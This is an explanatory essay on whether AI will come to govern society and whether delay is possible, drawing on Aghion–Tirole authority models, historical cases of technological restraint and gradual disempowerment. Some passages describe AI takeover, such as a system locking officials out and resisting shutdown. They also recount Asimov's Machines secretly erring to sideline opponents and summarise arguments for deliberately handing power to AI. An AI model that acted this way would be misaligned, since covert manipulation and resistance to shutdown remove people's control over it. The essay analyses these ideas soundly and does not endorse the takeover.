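# Whether advanced AI will come to govern society, and whether delay could change that

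## What it would mean for AI to govern, and what counts as delay

AI government means that AI systems effectively control most important public and economic decisions, whether or not any law gives them that role. Some writers expect it because they think machines will make such decisions better, faster or more cheaply than officials and managers do. Others expect people to stay in charge. The discussion draws on economics, political theory and technical work on AI safety. Since 2025 it has also included policy proposals, among them an international halt to the most dangerous AI research and a detailed plan for the United States and China to slow it by ten years.

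The debate conflates three questions: whether AI will come to govern, whether people could delay that and for how long, and whether working on delay would do more good than working on the institutions in which AI systems will operate.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that full automation, meaning machines that can do every job a person can do at lower cost, will come whatever anyone decides. The essay ends with a recruitment notice for engineers to join their company, Mechanize. They hardly discuss government, though full automation would include the jobs of ministers and judges. They concede that delay or regulation may be possible, and argue separately, on the basis of medical cures and material abundance, that delay would be a mistake. A reader could therefore accept their forecast and still favor delay, since someone who fears full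 automation has reason to care when it arrives even if it is certain to come.

### Four steps of delegation

"AI governs" can describe very different arrangements. Take an imaginary national agency that decides claims for disability benefit.

At the lowest level of authority, AI advises. A caseworker reads a claimant's medical file, asks the system for a summary and a suggested outcome, and writes the decision herself. At the second level, AI reads the file and drafts the award or refusal, but an officer must approve it before it goes out. At the third, AI decides within delegated powers. The agency's rules let the system settle every claim below a certain sum, and an officer sees the file only if the claimant appeals. At the highest level, AI holds office or legal rights. A statute names the system as the deciding authority, and a minister who dislikes its awards has to change the law or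 go to court, much as she would with an independent tribunal.

In practice, power can move much earlier than the upper two steps, where the legal right to decide changes hands. An officer who must approve two hundred drafts in an eight-hour day has a little over two minutes for each. She can refuse any of them, but she will rarely know which to refuse. Even a caseworker who only takes advice has in effect given up the decision if she never departs from it.

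An AI government would require most ministries, courts, banks and large firms to have reached the same step as the benefit agency. One agency would not be enough, whatever step it had reached.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have a standard way to describe the difference between signing a decision and making it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. They mainly had companies in mind, where shareholders have limited control over boards and top executives often approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny, but they note that a country's president also actually controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

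Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among several projects. Neither knows at the start what any project is worth, and each can spend effort on finding out. The superior learns the facts with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. She can always overrule him, and when she knows the facts she simply picks the project she likes best. When she does not know and he does, she approves his proposal, since a guess of her own might turn out much worse. When neither knows, they do nothing. So the subordinate decides in effect with probability

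(1 − E)e.

Suppose the officer in the benefit agency masters one file in twenty (E = 0.05) and the AI system masters nineteen in twenty (e = 0.95). The system then decides 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the cases. The officer decides 5%, and in the remaining cases, a little under 5%, neither knows enough to act. Her signature is still on every letter. If the same numbers held throughout a state, AI would govern it, even though every minister, judge and board member kept their title.

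Whether that is bad for the officer depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, written α. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how good the subordinate's favourite project is, on average, for the superior. If her own best project is worth B to her, she can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB, before subtracting anything for her effort. With the numbers above, she gets about 86% of B when α is 0.9 and about 23% when α is 0.2. She signs in both cases, because even a poor proposal is better for her than none, so an outsider cannot tell from her signature whether the decisions serve her. The nearest counterpart of α in writing on AI is alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its developers or users intend.

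The model also gives a reason to expect E to fall as AI improves. The superior's gain from a little more checking is proportional to 1 − αe. With α at 0.9, her gain is 0.55B if the subordinate knows the facts half the time, but 0.145B, roughly a quarter as much, if the subordinate knows them 95% of the time. The subordinate's share of real authority therefore grows both because it knows the facts more often and because the superior checks less. Aghion and Tirole find that two further conditions increase that share: overload, where one superior answers for many subordinates, and urgency, where a late decision is worth little. A government that buys AI to handle more cases more quickly creates both conditions.

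Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that the superior's helplessness rests on an assumption. In their main case, no proposal the subordinate might make leaves her worse off than doing nothing. If some proposals would do her real harm, and she can verify the evidence he shows her, she can refuse to sign until he has ruled out the harmful ones. Similarly, an officer who cannot judge a whole file may still be able to insist on proof that a refusal does not break the law. This gives the officer less power than choosing would, and it depends on evidence that a person can check.

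Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates withhold because they expect a refusal. They also suggest observing whose favor people seek. By that test, real authority has passed from a minister to her AI system when lobbyists stop courting her and start trying to influence the data the system learns from.

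Isaac Asimov described such a case in his 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict". In 2052, four computers called the Machines run the economies of the world's four regions under an elected World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley. The Machines begin to make small errors that harm people and companies in a movement opposed to them. Byerley suspects the movement of disobeying the Machines' instructions and proposes to suppress it. His adviser Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines make the errors on purpose, to keep their opponents from power, and hide this to avoid provoking resistance. Byerley remains in office. When he recoils, Calvin replies that humanity never controlled its own future, because economic and natural forces had always dictated its choices. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) opens with lines from the story and argues that such an outcome could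 be good.

### Takeover, handover and gradual disempowerment

The same end state can come about in several ways. In a takeover, AI systems seize power against the will of the people and institutions that hold it. For example, the benefit system might lock the officers out and resist every attempt to switch it off. In a handover, people transfer authority on purpose, as when a parliament passes a statute that makes the system the deciding authority. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named another route, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without anyone seizing power. This could happen in the benefit agency if management stopped replacing officers who retire because the system's drafts are good, until no one there could judge a file unaided.

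Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote the essay while a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, describes one good handover in which AI systems take on more and more critical decisions because they are better at them, and grants that this resembles gradual disempowerment. In this account, the good handover differs in that its AI systems are morally scrupulous instead of short-sighted profit-maximizers. A citizen might instead care whether anyone ever put the choice to a vote. Bentham's Bulldog expects that even a slow process will include some distinct decisions of that sort, such as whether to give AI systems control over the legal system.

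A handover can also be partial. The forecasters at AI Futures Project offer their scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction, and call the course it recommends Plan A. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains the last stage in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Once people are very certain that AI systems are fully aligned, they give those systems what he calls the sovereignty layer of government and keep the policy layer. A president would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI system would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

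### How capable AI is now

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI systems.

Accounts from 2026 describe AI systems as strong but uneven. Astral Codex Ten credits the forecasters behind Plan A with predicting that coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision, would spread quickly in early 2026. Bentham's Bulldog, writing in June 2026, would generally prefer the judgment of the AI model Claude to that of most presidents, but admits that current models invent facts, struggle with long tasks and lack stable preferences. Forecasts of what comes next differ widely. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing decisive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought,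 argues that there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than people within a decade. It bases this on the growth of compute in notable training runs, which had risen about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Barnett and colleagues call full automation inevitable but give no date. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, allows that AI might yield only a few useful innovations in the 2040s, and says that he would then be "wrong about everything". The early dates depend on trends continuing, which no one can yet verify.

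### Months, years, decades, for good

"Delay" covers very different proposals. A delay of months gives time to finish a round of tests, repair a fault or pass an emergency law. Its value depends on how fast events are moving. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At that pace, six months would bring as much change as five years did before. The paper uses the example of the Cuban missile crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within a day would have been different and far riskier.

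Plan A describes a delay of years, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the aim was for development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". A decade is long enough to build an inspection regime or carry out a large research programme, and many of the same officials would see it through.

Some people want a delay of decades. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, one participant favoured heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and guessed that in many cases these alone would delay advanced AI by 15 to 30 years. Another hoped to use the time to raise human intelligence, but those on the scenario's side of the discussion thought this was very unlikely to reach most people even in 60 years. Governments and whole generations of officials change over such a span, so the delay would have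 to continue after the people who agreed to it are gone.

A permanent ban does not count as delay, and few proposals in this debate go that far. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while people keep the use of current, safe applications. The halt has no end date, and if the safety condition is never met, it becomes in effect a permanent ban. Whether it remains a delay therefore depends heavily on who judges when development is safe.

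A delay can limit AI's capabilities or the authority governments give it. Capability restraint, a deliberate limit on how fast or how far AI advances, leaves governments free to delegate more and more to the systems they already have. Plan A pauses in the mid-2030s at AI on the level of the best human minds, and in those same years such systems become able to do most white-collar work and advise voters and politicians. On the arithmetic above, they could hold most real authority well before anyone builds a superintelligence. A state could instead let companies build what they like but forbid any AI system to refuse a benefit claim.

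### Five positions

Five positions dominate the debate, and they answer the three questions differently.

| Position | Will AI govern? | Can people delay it? | Delay or better institutions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI cannot be stopped | Yes, in the long run, if full automation extends to government | For a time, but not for good | Neither; faster development does more good |
| Competition will move power from people to AI | Yes by default, without anyone choosing it | With difficulty, since those who hold back lose ground to those who do not | Both may help, but no one has a concrete, plausible plan |
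| People will go on governing | No; people keep real authority and use AI as a tool | There is little that needs delaying | Institutions, through ordinary law and regulation |
| People should hand power to AI on purpose | Probably, and it should, once AI systems have passed demanding tests | Perhaps for a while; human control is unlikely to last for ever | The character of the AI systems matters more than the date |
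| Slow AI down first | Perhaps, and safely only after alignment is secure | Yes, by years or decades, if the United States and China agree | Delay first, because alignment research and institutions both need the time |

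## The argument that advanced AI cannot be stopped, tested against history

The claim that no one can stop advanced AI is a special case of technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and economic incentives, rather than human choices, determine which technologies arise and roughly when. Barnett and colleagues hold a strong form of this view, comparing humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. On this view, an engineer who refuses to work on full automation only leaves the work to someone else.

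Barnett and colleagues want to hire engineers for Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, and they benefit if those engineers believe that refusing makes no difference. That is a good reason to check the examples Barnett and colleagues give closely, but it does not show that any of them is wrong.

Scholars often use the same term for a different claim. In *Acting Upon Us*, Tudge and Schmitt (2026) define technological determinism as the idea that technology alone shapes society, and report that the field of science and technology studies has conclusively rejected it. Barnett and colleagues mainly argue that physics and economics shape technology, so the rejection doesn't apply to most of their case. A person can also hold the scholars' version without accepting the Mechanize conclusion. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist argues that the way a society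 produces its goods predicts much about how it is run, but still thinks that people can influence how automation arrives.

### How the argument runs

Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions depend on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Once those earlier inventions exist, they say, the next one follows quickly, and often several people make it at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process still used to smelt the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both had a jet engine running by April 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design the same day. Barnett and colleagues also infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train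 a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Barnett and colleagues then compare the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had developed apart for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Yet both had irrigated fields, street grids around central squares, currency, tax officials and professional armies under a monarch. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies find whatever their culture.

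To account for deliberate restraint, they add that people can easily give up a technology when a substitute works about as well and costs nearly as little. They argue that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage that nothing else provides.

They argue that AI is a technology of this kind, because a machine can in principle do any task. They also reject the hope that companies will build only tools that assist workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum must still go into every room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They therefore expect AI to assist people in the short run and replace them in the long run.

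Since they concede delay and regulation, their conclusion is narrower than their title suggests: humanity cannot forgo such a technology altogether.

### Simultaneous invention and the missing carts

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had taken up another trade, Americans would very probably still have had the telephone in the 1870s. But simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence about the choices of whole societies. Hall and Héroult could draw on the same chemistry and hope to sell to the same market, and no government had outlawed their work. We cannot infer from their simultaneous success what would have happened if a law had bound them both.

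The examples also come only from inventions that arrived promptly, while others came after long delays. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes the case of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans were dying of bacterial illnesses each year. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collects longer delays in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas suggests that neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models, may also have come decades late because early funding and attention went to a rival approach.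 If he is right, the two years before GPT-4 show how long the wait was when companies were eager to build.

The comparison with the Aztecs is also weak on one point, the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues name among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. Luke Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. (Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual people, so he too has a commercial interest in this argument.) Some historians attribute the lack of carts to a lack of suitable animals. Drago doubts this, since people can push carts and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas without ever harnessing them. If the historians are right, the Aztecs faced different constraints, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but if Drago is right, a whole civilisation passed over an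 efficient solution for a very long time. The example does not settle the dispute, but it shows how much variation is allowed by the claim that civilisations develop "roughly" the same technologies in "roughly" the same order.

*are technologies inevitable* gives reasons on both sides. Small-scale replays of technological history suggest that early accidents have lasting effects "big enough to notice", because a design that gets a lead by luck tends to extend it. But there may be few useful possibilities, and many routes may lead to them. Both could be true of AI. People might reach very capable machines by almost any route and still have considerable influence over what kind they build and when.

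### Six attempts at restraint

Barnett and colleagues discuss six technologies that governments tried to hold back.

| Technology | What governments or professions restrained | For how long | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | New reactors in some countries | Since the 1960s in the United States, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany | Coal, oil, gas, hydroelectricity | Many plants never built; France built far more freely |
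| Nuclear weapons | Spread to new states | By treaty since 1968 | None of similar power, though some states had a nuclear-armed ally | Ten states built them; most programmes stopped |
| Human cloning | Birth of cloned people | About one generation | Ordinary conception, fertility treatment | No confirmed case |
| Printing press | What printers could publish | 15th and 16th centuries | Copying by hand, far slower | Protestantism grew anyway |
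| Industrial machinery | Export from Britain | 1770s to 1843 | Hand work | Smugglers took designs abroad, and industries grew there |
| Strong encryption | Use and export without government access | About five years in the 1990s | Weaker codes | Software spread worldwide |

The substitutes for nuclear power were worse than "nearly as cheap" suggests. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from Jeffrey Heninger's studies of this and two other cases for the research group AI Impacts. Safety oversight in the United States raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Some countries have lost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by doing without reactors. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a lower financial loss of one to ten billion dollars a year. Even the lower figure is a heavy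 loss, but countries could bear it, and none faced ruin for lack of reactors. The case fits the rule about substitutes if "nearly as cheap" means "bearable".

Korzekwa also describes how restraint in building nuclear plants led to more restraint. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction, as usually happens with new technology. Regulation and protest then reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high cost became a further reason not to build. He is unsure whether limits on the use of AI would slow its development in the same way, because developers may be able to improve dangerous systems without releasing them widely.

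Nuclear weapons are meant to be the decisive case, since nothing else matches them. Barnett and colleagues are right that nobody prevented their invention and that several states kept building them despite international efforts. But Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Only ten states ever built the bomb, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Some of the states that stopped could rely on an ally's arsenal, so the record does not refute the rule. But it suggests that while somebody will probably build a technology that offers an overwhelming advantage, it is much less certain that everybody will.

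Korzekwa notes that two nuclear plants pose about twice the waste problem of one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restraint that worked as well on AI as it has on reactors would still be inadequate, because one developer could still build such a system.

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample. Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and no one has since confirmed the birth of a cloned person. Barnett and colleagues argue that this is because cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give a country a real competitive edge. This is plausible, since a clone needs some twenty years to grow up. Grace adds that hardly any country pursues genetic modification of people either, without any explicit agreement among them, and that China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.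 But if slow returns explain the lack of human cloning, the rule exempts every technology with a slow return as well as every technology with a substitute, so it covers fewer cases. If AI were held back for as long as cloning has been, many advocates of delay would also have all the time they ask for.

The printing press, machinery and encryption had already been invented when governments tried to control their spread or use. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but did not try to abolish printing, and Barnett and colleagues measure the failure of these controls by the growth of Protestantism, which is an effect of what people read. Britain wanted machines for itself and tried to keep them from foreigners. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government built-in access.

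Stopping an invention may be much easier than stopping its spread. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives two reasons. Few countries have all the capital, educated people, rule of law and prospect of profit that innovation needs, and once a technology exists, others can copy the design and see that it is worth having. The failure to contain encryption is therefore better evidence about containing a finished AI model than about preventing one that nobody has yet trained. Even for a finished model the comparison is imperfect, because anyone could copy encryption software at almost no cost. Korzekwa expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that inspectors can track. Technologies can also spread slowly. China kept the secret of silk-making from reaching the West for centuries after the Silk Road opened, although foreigners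 badly wanted silk.

Barnett and colleagues do not estimate how much restrictions delayed the spread of any of these technologies, which is the figure that matters to anyone interested in delay. Smuggling shows that some people evaded Britain's ban, but the ban may still have delayed the technology's spread.

### Technologies that people gave up

Six cases picked to support an argument are limited evidence. Maas has tried to assemble a fuller record, a list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but cautioned that many still need much further analysis. The best examples are weapons. The United States dropped plans for a nuclear-powered cruise missile, among other exotic weapons, because of its treaty commitments and concern about risks. The American, British and Soviet governments all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb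 planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The civilian cases include OGAS, an early Soviet plan for something like an internet, which a committee cancelled.

Maas argues that any such list is probably too short, because proposals that nobody built get less attention than weapons that appeared and treaties that failed, and may not be recorded at all. Historians can also misread the cases they do find. When a state rejects a powerful technology because of its risks, people later tend to assume that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas accepts that officials sometimes did think a technology was unworkable or too expensive. In a few cases, he finds that they acted out of genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure.

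Grace gives a shorter list of nine kinds of technology in which concern about safety or ethics seems to have drastically slowed research or uptake, including fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and the development of recreational drugs. Her most striking example is the ban by the American drug regulator, the FDA, on human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s. The bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they act against are "feebler than commonly thought". She makes clear that it is her own guess that these technologies are valuable.

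AI Impacts, which also published Grace's essay, has investigated three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. It also lists eleven plausible cases that it has not investigated, and three other uninvestigated cases in which people passed up a technology for other reasons.

Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at one to ten trillion dollars a year, for a cost of one to ten billion. Climate scientists and activists have nevertheless prevented even small experiments, partly because of a taboo on the subject. Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, did much to end that taboo by publishing an article on the idea in 2006. The number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years, but the experiments still did not happen.

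In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, which AI Impacts estimates would have saved over a trillion dollars and at least 100,000 lives. Researchers ran the first Covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the ordinary way.

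These sums are enormous, but it is unclear who would have received them. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited, and Pfizer would have sold about the same number of doses two months later. AI developers, by contrast, clearly expect to capture much of the value they create. Barnett and colleagues make their strong claim only about technologies that give adopters a quick, overwhelming advantage. None of the three cases that AI Impacts studied clearly shows anyone turning down such an advantage. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes come closest.

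Neither Maas nor Grace offers a representative sample, and neither claims to. According to the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing, and then chose promising ones. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it cannot show how often attempts at restraint succeed, because nobody collected the failed attempts too. The lists also overlap, so they are not independent counts.

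Some entries may not be cases of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to the more masculine image of petrol engines and a taste for touring, but heavy batteries with a short range would explain it at least as well. Hovertrains and nuclear-powered aircraft may simply have been poor investments. A state can also publicly renounce a weapon while secretly working on it, as Korzekwa notes the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. These errors inflate the count, whereas forgotten cases reduce it, and no one knows which effect is larger.

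The lists refute the claim that people never turn down a valuable technology. They cannot show how likely restraint is for AI, and Maas is cautious on that question. Past restraint was often easier because the technology took a long time to develop and yielded nothing to sell along the way, because a single institution was in charge, or because the public was strongly averse to it. Maas finds these conditions weak or absent in AI.

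### Choosing the order and the form

Drago accepts that most technologies depend on earlier ones, but he denies that this fixes the order in which a society develops those already within reach. It can build bigger shields, for example, without waiting for bigger arrows. He favours differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

His best example is energy, which reverses the rule about substitutes. For a long time nothing could replace coal and oil at a similar price. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power while they were still uneconomic, production grew, costs fell, and renewable energy now competes with fossil fuels. So people who want to restrain something can try to develop a substitute if none exists.

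Drago would like the same for AI. He proposes models that each serve one person and learn from that person's knowledge, cheap systems that small groups can run on their own machines, and powerful but narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These would let people do more instead of replacing them. He expects makers of such tools to improve them quickly, because there are many more individual customers than companies seeking to automate their staff's work.

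The comparison with energy is doubtful. A household loses nothing by switching from coal to wind power because the electricity is the same, but an assisted worker and a fully automatic system may not produce the same amount, as the example with the cleaner illustrates. Drago concedes that assisted people may not remain competitive at every task for ever, and that the market for his tools would shrink if automation took away customers' incomes first. He wrote in late 2025, when he could still cite descriptions of AI agents as "stumbling", but coding agents spread quickly only months later, so the opportunity he describes may be brief. He does not guarantee success, and says that Mechanize cannot guarantee its own forecast either.

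He also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable. If people pass over a technology, defenders of the position can always reply that it offered no decisive advantage, or that someone will build it later. This criticism is partly unfair, since Barnett and colleagues do name their conditions and say in advance that AI meets them. But they set no date for full automation, so no number of years without it would prove their forecast wrong.

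Jan Kulveit, first-named author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes another of Barnett and colleagues' assumptions, that humanity's ability to act together will stay as it is. He agrees that humanity is not very coordinated today, but he sees a trend towards more deliberate large-scale action. He argues that a civilisation that could act on its intentions could also choose its technological path, but he expects a race between people building tools for coordination and people making human labour worthless as fast as they can.

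The evidence from simultaneous invention is limited because it shows what happens when no rule binds all the inventors. In 1519 no treaty could have bound both the Spanish and the Aztecs, but in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was a fairly easy test, since chemists could supply replacements. Kulveit does not measure the growth in the ability to coordinate that he describes, and it could be too slow to matter for AI.

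### A dispute about how to read history

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines the kind of argument the Mechanize essay makes, though it was written nine months earlier. It compares people who expect AI at or above the human level to transform society with people who doubt it. Fisher and Severini argue that most of the disagreement stems from different readings of the past and from three questions that science cannot settle: whether intelligence without biology is possible, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate.

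They give examples of confident forecasts both that growth would accelerate and that it would level off. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of such extrapolations, fitted data on internet use in the early 2000s to a curve that flattens out, and expected use to level off at around 72%. In the United States it has since reached about 92% and is still rising.

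This criticism only partly applies to Barnett and colleagues, who rely more on incentives than on curves and do not claim that progress must accelerate. But they still had to decide which episodes are typical. Starting with the telephone rather than penicillin, for example, makes it look as though inventions arrive as soon as they can. Fisher and Severini go too far when they treat such questions as almost beyond evidence. The performance of newer AI systems surely bears on whether machines can be intelligent, and a proper sample of attempts at restraint would bear on whether restraint works.

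Their most useful point is that believing human-level AI is inevitable helps bring it about, because companies and states that are certain it is coming have a strong reason to hurry to build it first. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that influential people's belief in technology as the driver of history has real consequences whether or not it is true. A forecast that comes true in this way is still correct, but it comes true partly because people believed it, and they could have decided otherwise.

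### From invention to authority

Machines able to do every job would not necessarily govern, even if Barnett and colleagues are right that such machines will exist one day. Engineers train an AI system, but a parliament, ministry or board decides what it may settle on its own. States have possessed nuclear weapons for some eighty years and have not used one in war since 1945. Researchers have long known how to run human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, but ethics boards rarely allow them. In both cases, people have kept tight control over when an existing technology may be used.

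Korzekwa observes that regulators take the blame when something they approve goes wrong, get little credit when it goes well, and seldom answer for the good things they refuse. He thinks this helps explain how they can block technologies worth billions. A minister asked to let an AI system decide benefit claims without review would face similar incentives. The officers who decide these claims now are also an obvious substitute for the system. By the Mechanize rule, a ban on automated decisions should be able to hold as long as those officers are not much slower, costlier or worse than the machine.

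Such a ban protects only the officers' formal authority. They can still lose real authority by approving whatever the system proposes. The historical cases offer little guidance on preventing this because they involve visible steps that others can forbid. A new reactor needs a building permit, and a cloned child would need a clinic. An official can stop checking the system's proposals without taking any comparable step.

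The level of technology also doesn't determine who rules. In 1519 Spain and Venice had much the same ships, guns and printing presses, but Spain had a hereditary king and Venice had an elected doge. *Water Above the Ocean* argues that even an inevitable outcome can come about in different ways. It says Britain was bound to lose its empire because running it cost too much. Yet Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes, and India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

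The date of full automation is also open, even on Barnett and colleagues' account. They tell engineers that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it. If engineers can hasten it by joining, they can slow it by staying away, at least a little, and governments can presumably do more. The past delays range from eleven years for penicillin to about thirty for human cloning and much longer for the sawmill. None of these cases is similar enough to AI to show how long a delay would last. Grace warns against the common assumption in this debate that if people cannot stall a technology forever, they cannot gain any time at all.

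The argument that capable machines will come to govern once they are invented is incomplete without a reason why people who could keep their authority would give it up. Barnett and colleagues briefly offer one, writing that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world. That claim is about competition, so the history of invention cannot establish it.

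## The argument that competition will move power from people to AI

Competition could make people give up authority that they would rather keep. Once machines judge better and faster than people, a bank or an army that insists on human judgement will lose ground to a rival that relies on machines. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this pressure could leave people unable to steer society, even without a sudden leap in AI capability. It would happen gradually as managers, ministers and customers kept choosing the better or cheaper option.

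They argue that this could happen because institutions have served people partly out of dependence on them. Voters, strikers and customers influence governments and companies on purpose. But both also have to look after people to some extent because they cannot run without workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. People therefore dominate both production and demand. Their influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have committed genocide while depending entirely on people, but add that regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

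### Why employers would stop needing people

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could both decide what needs doing and do it, across nearly all mental work. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the compute and run it day and night. Governments tax wages and regulate employment, but few such taxes or rules apply to AI labour. Employers and students who expect this shift will also invest less in training, so human skill will fall behind even sooner.

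Economists usually reply that the quantity of work is not fixed, and that even someone who is worse at everything can earn a wage at whatever they are least bad at. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts the principle. But in a January 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that practical costs can still make people not worth hiring. Companies don't want to employ twelve-year-olds, for example, even at a dollar an hour. He expects that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation will one day look as irresponsible as letting a visiting child do it.

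### A model of wages

People could keep their jobs and still lose nearly all their economic weight. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages if machines can do all valuable work and the supply of compute grows without limit. He is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. In his model, people and computers can replace each other in any task, at a price:

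X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of work done on the task, L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one person. Restrepo treats customers' preference for a human therapist as a high α, because a machine would have to be better than a person for those customers to choose it.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if growth cannot continue without more of it. His examples include energy, logistics, policing, defence and decision making. Other work is supplementary, such as the arts, hospitality and, he suggests, judging. He shows that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, because the limited number of human workers would otherwise hold back everything else. People may still work alongside the machines, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human. If his examples are right, people could still run the courts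 after machines had taken over much of the work of ministries and police forces.

The result is simplest when all work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skill. With Q now standing for all the compute in the economy and L for all the workers, output becomes

Y = A(Q + αL)

where A is the output from one more unit of compute. Each worker earns Aα, the value of the compute that could do the same work.

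Suppose it takes 50 units of compute to replace an accountant, and a unit of compute earns $1,000 a year in other uses. No employer will pay her more than $50,000 a year, because machines could do her work for that. Competition between employers keeps her wage from falling much lower, because whoever hires her saves compute worth $50,000. With 100 accountants and 5,000 units of compute, this economy produces $10 million a year, and half of it goes to wages. If the compute grows to 495,000 units, output rises to $500 million. Each accountant still earns $50,000, but wages fall to 1% of income.

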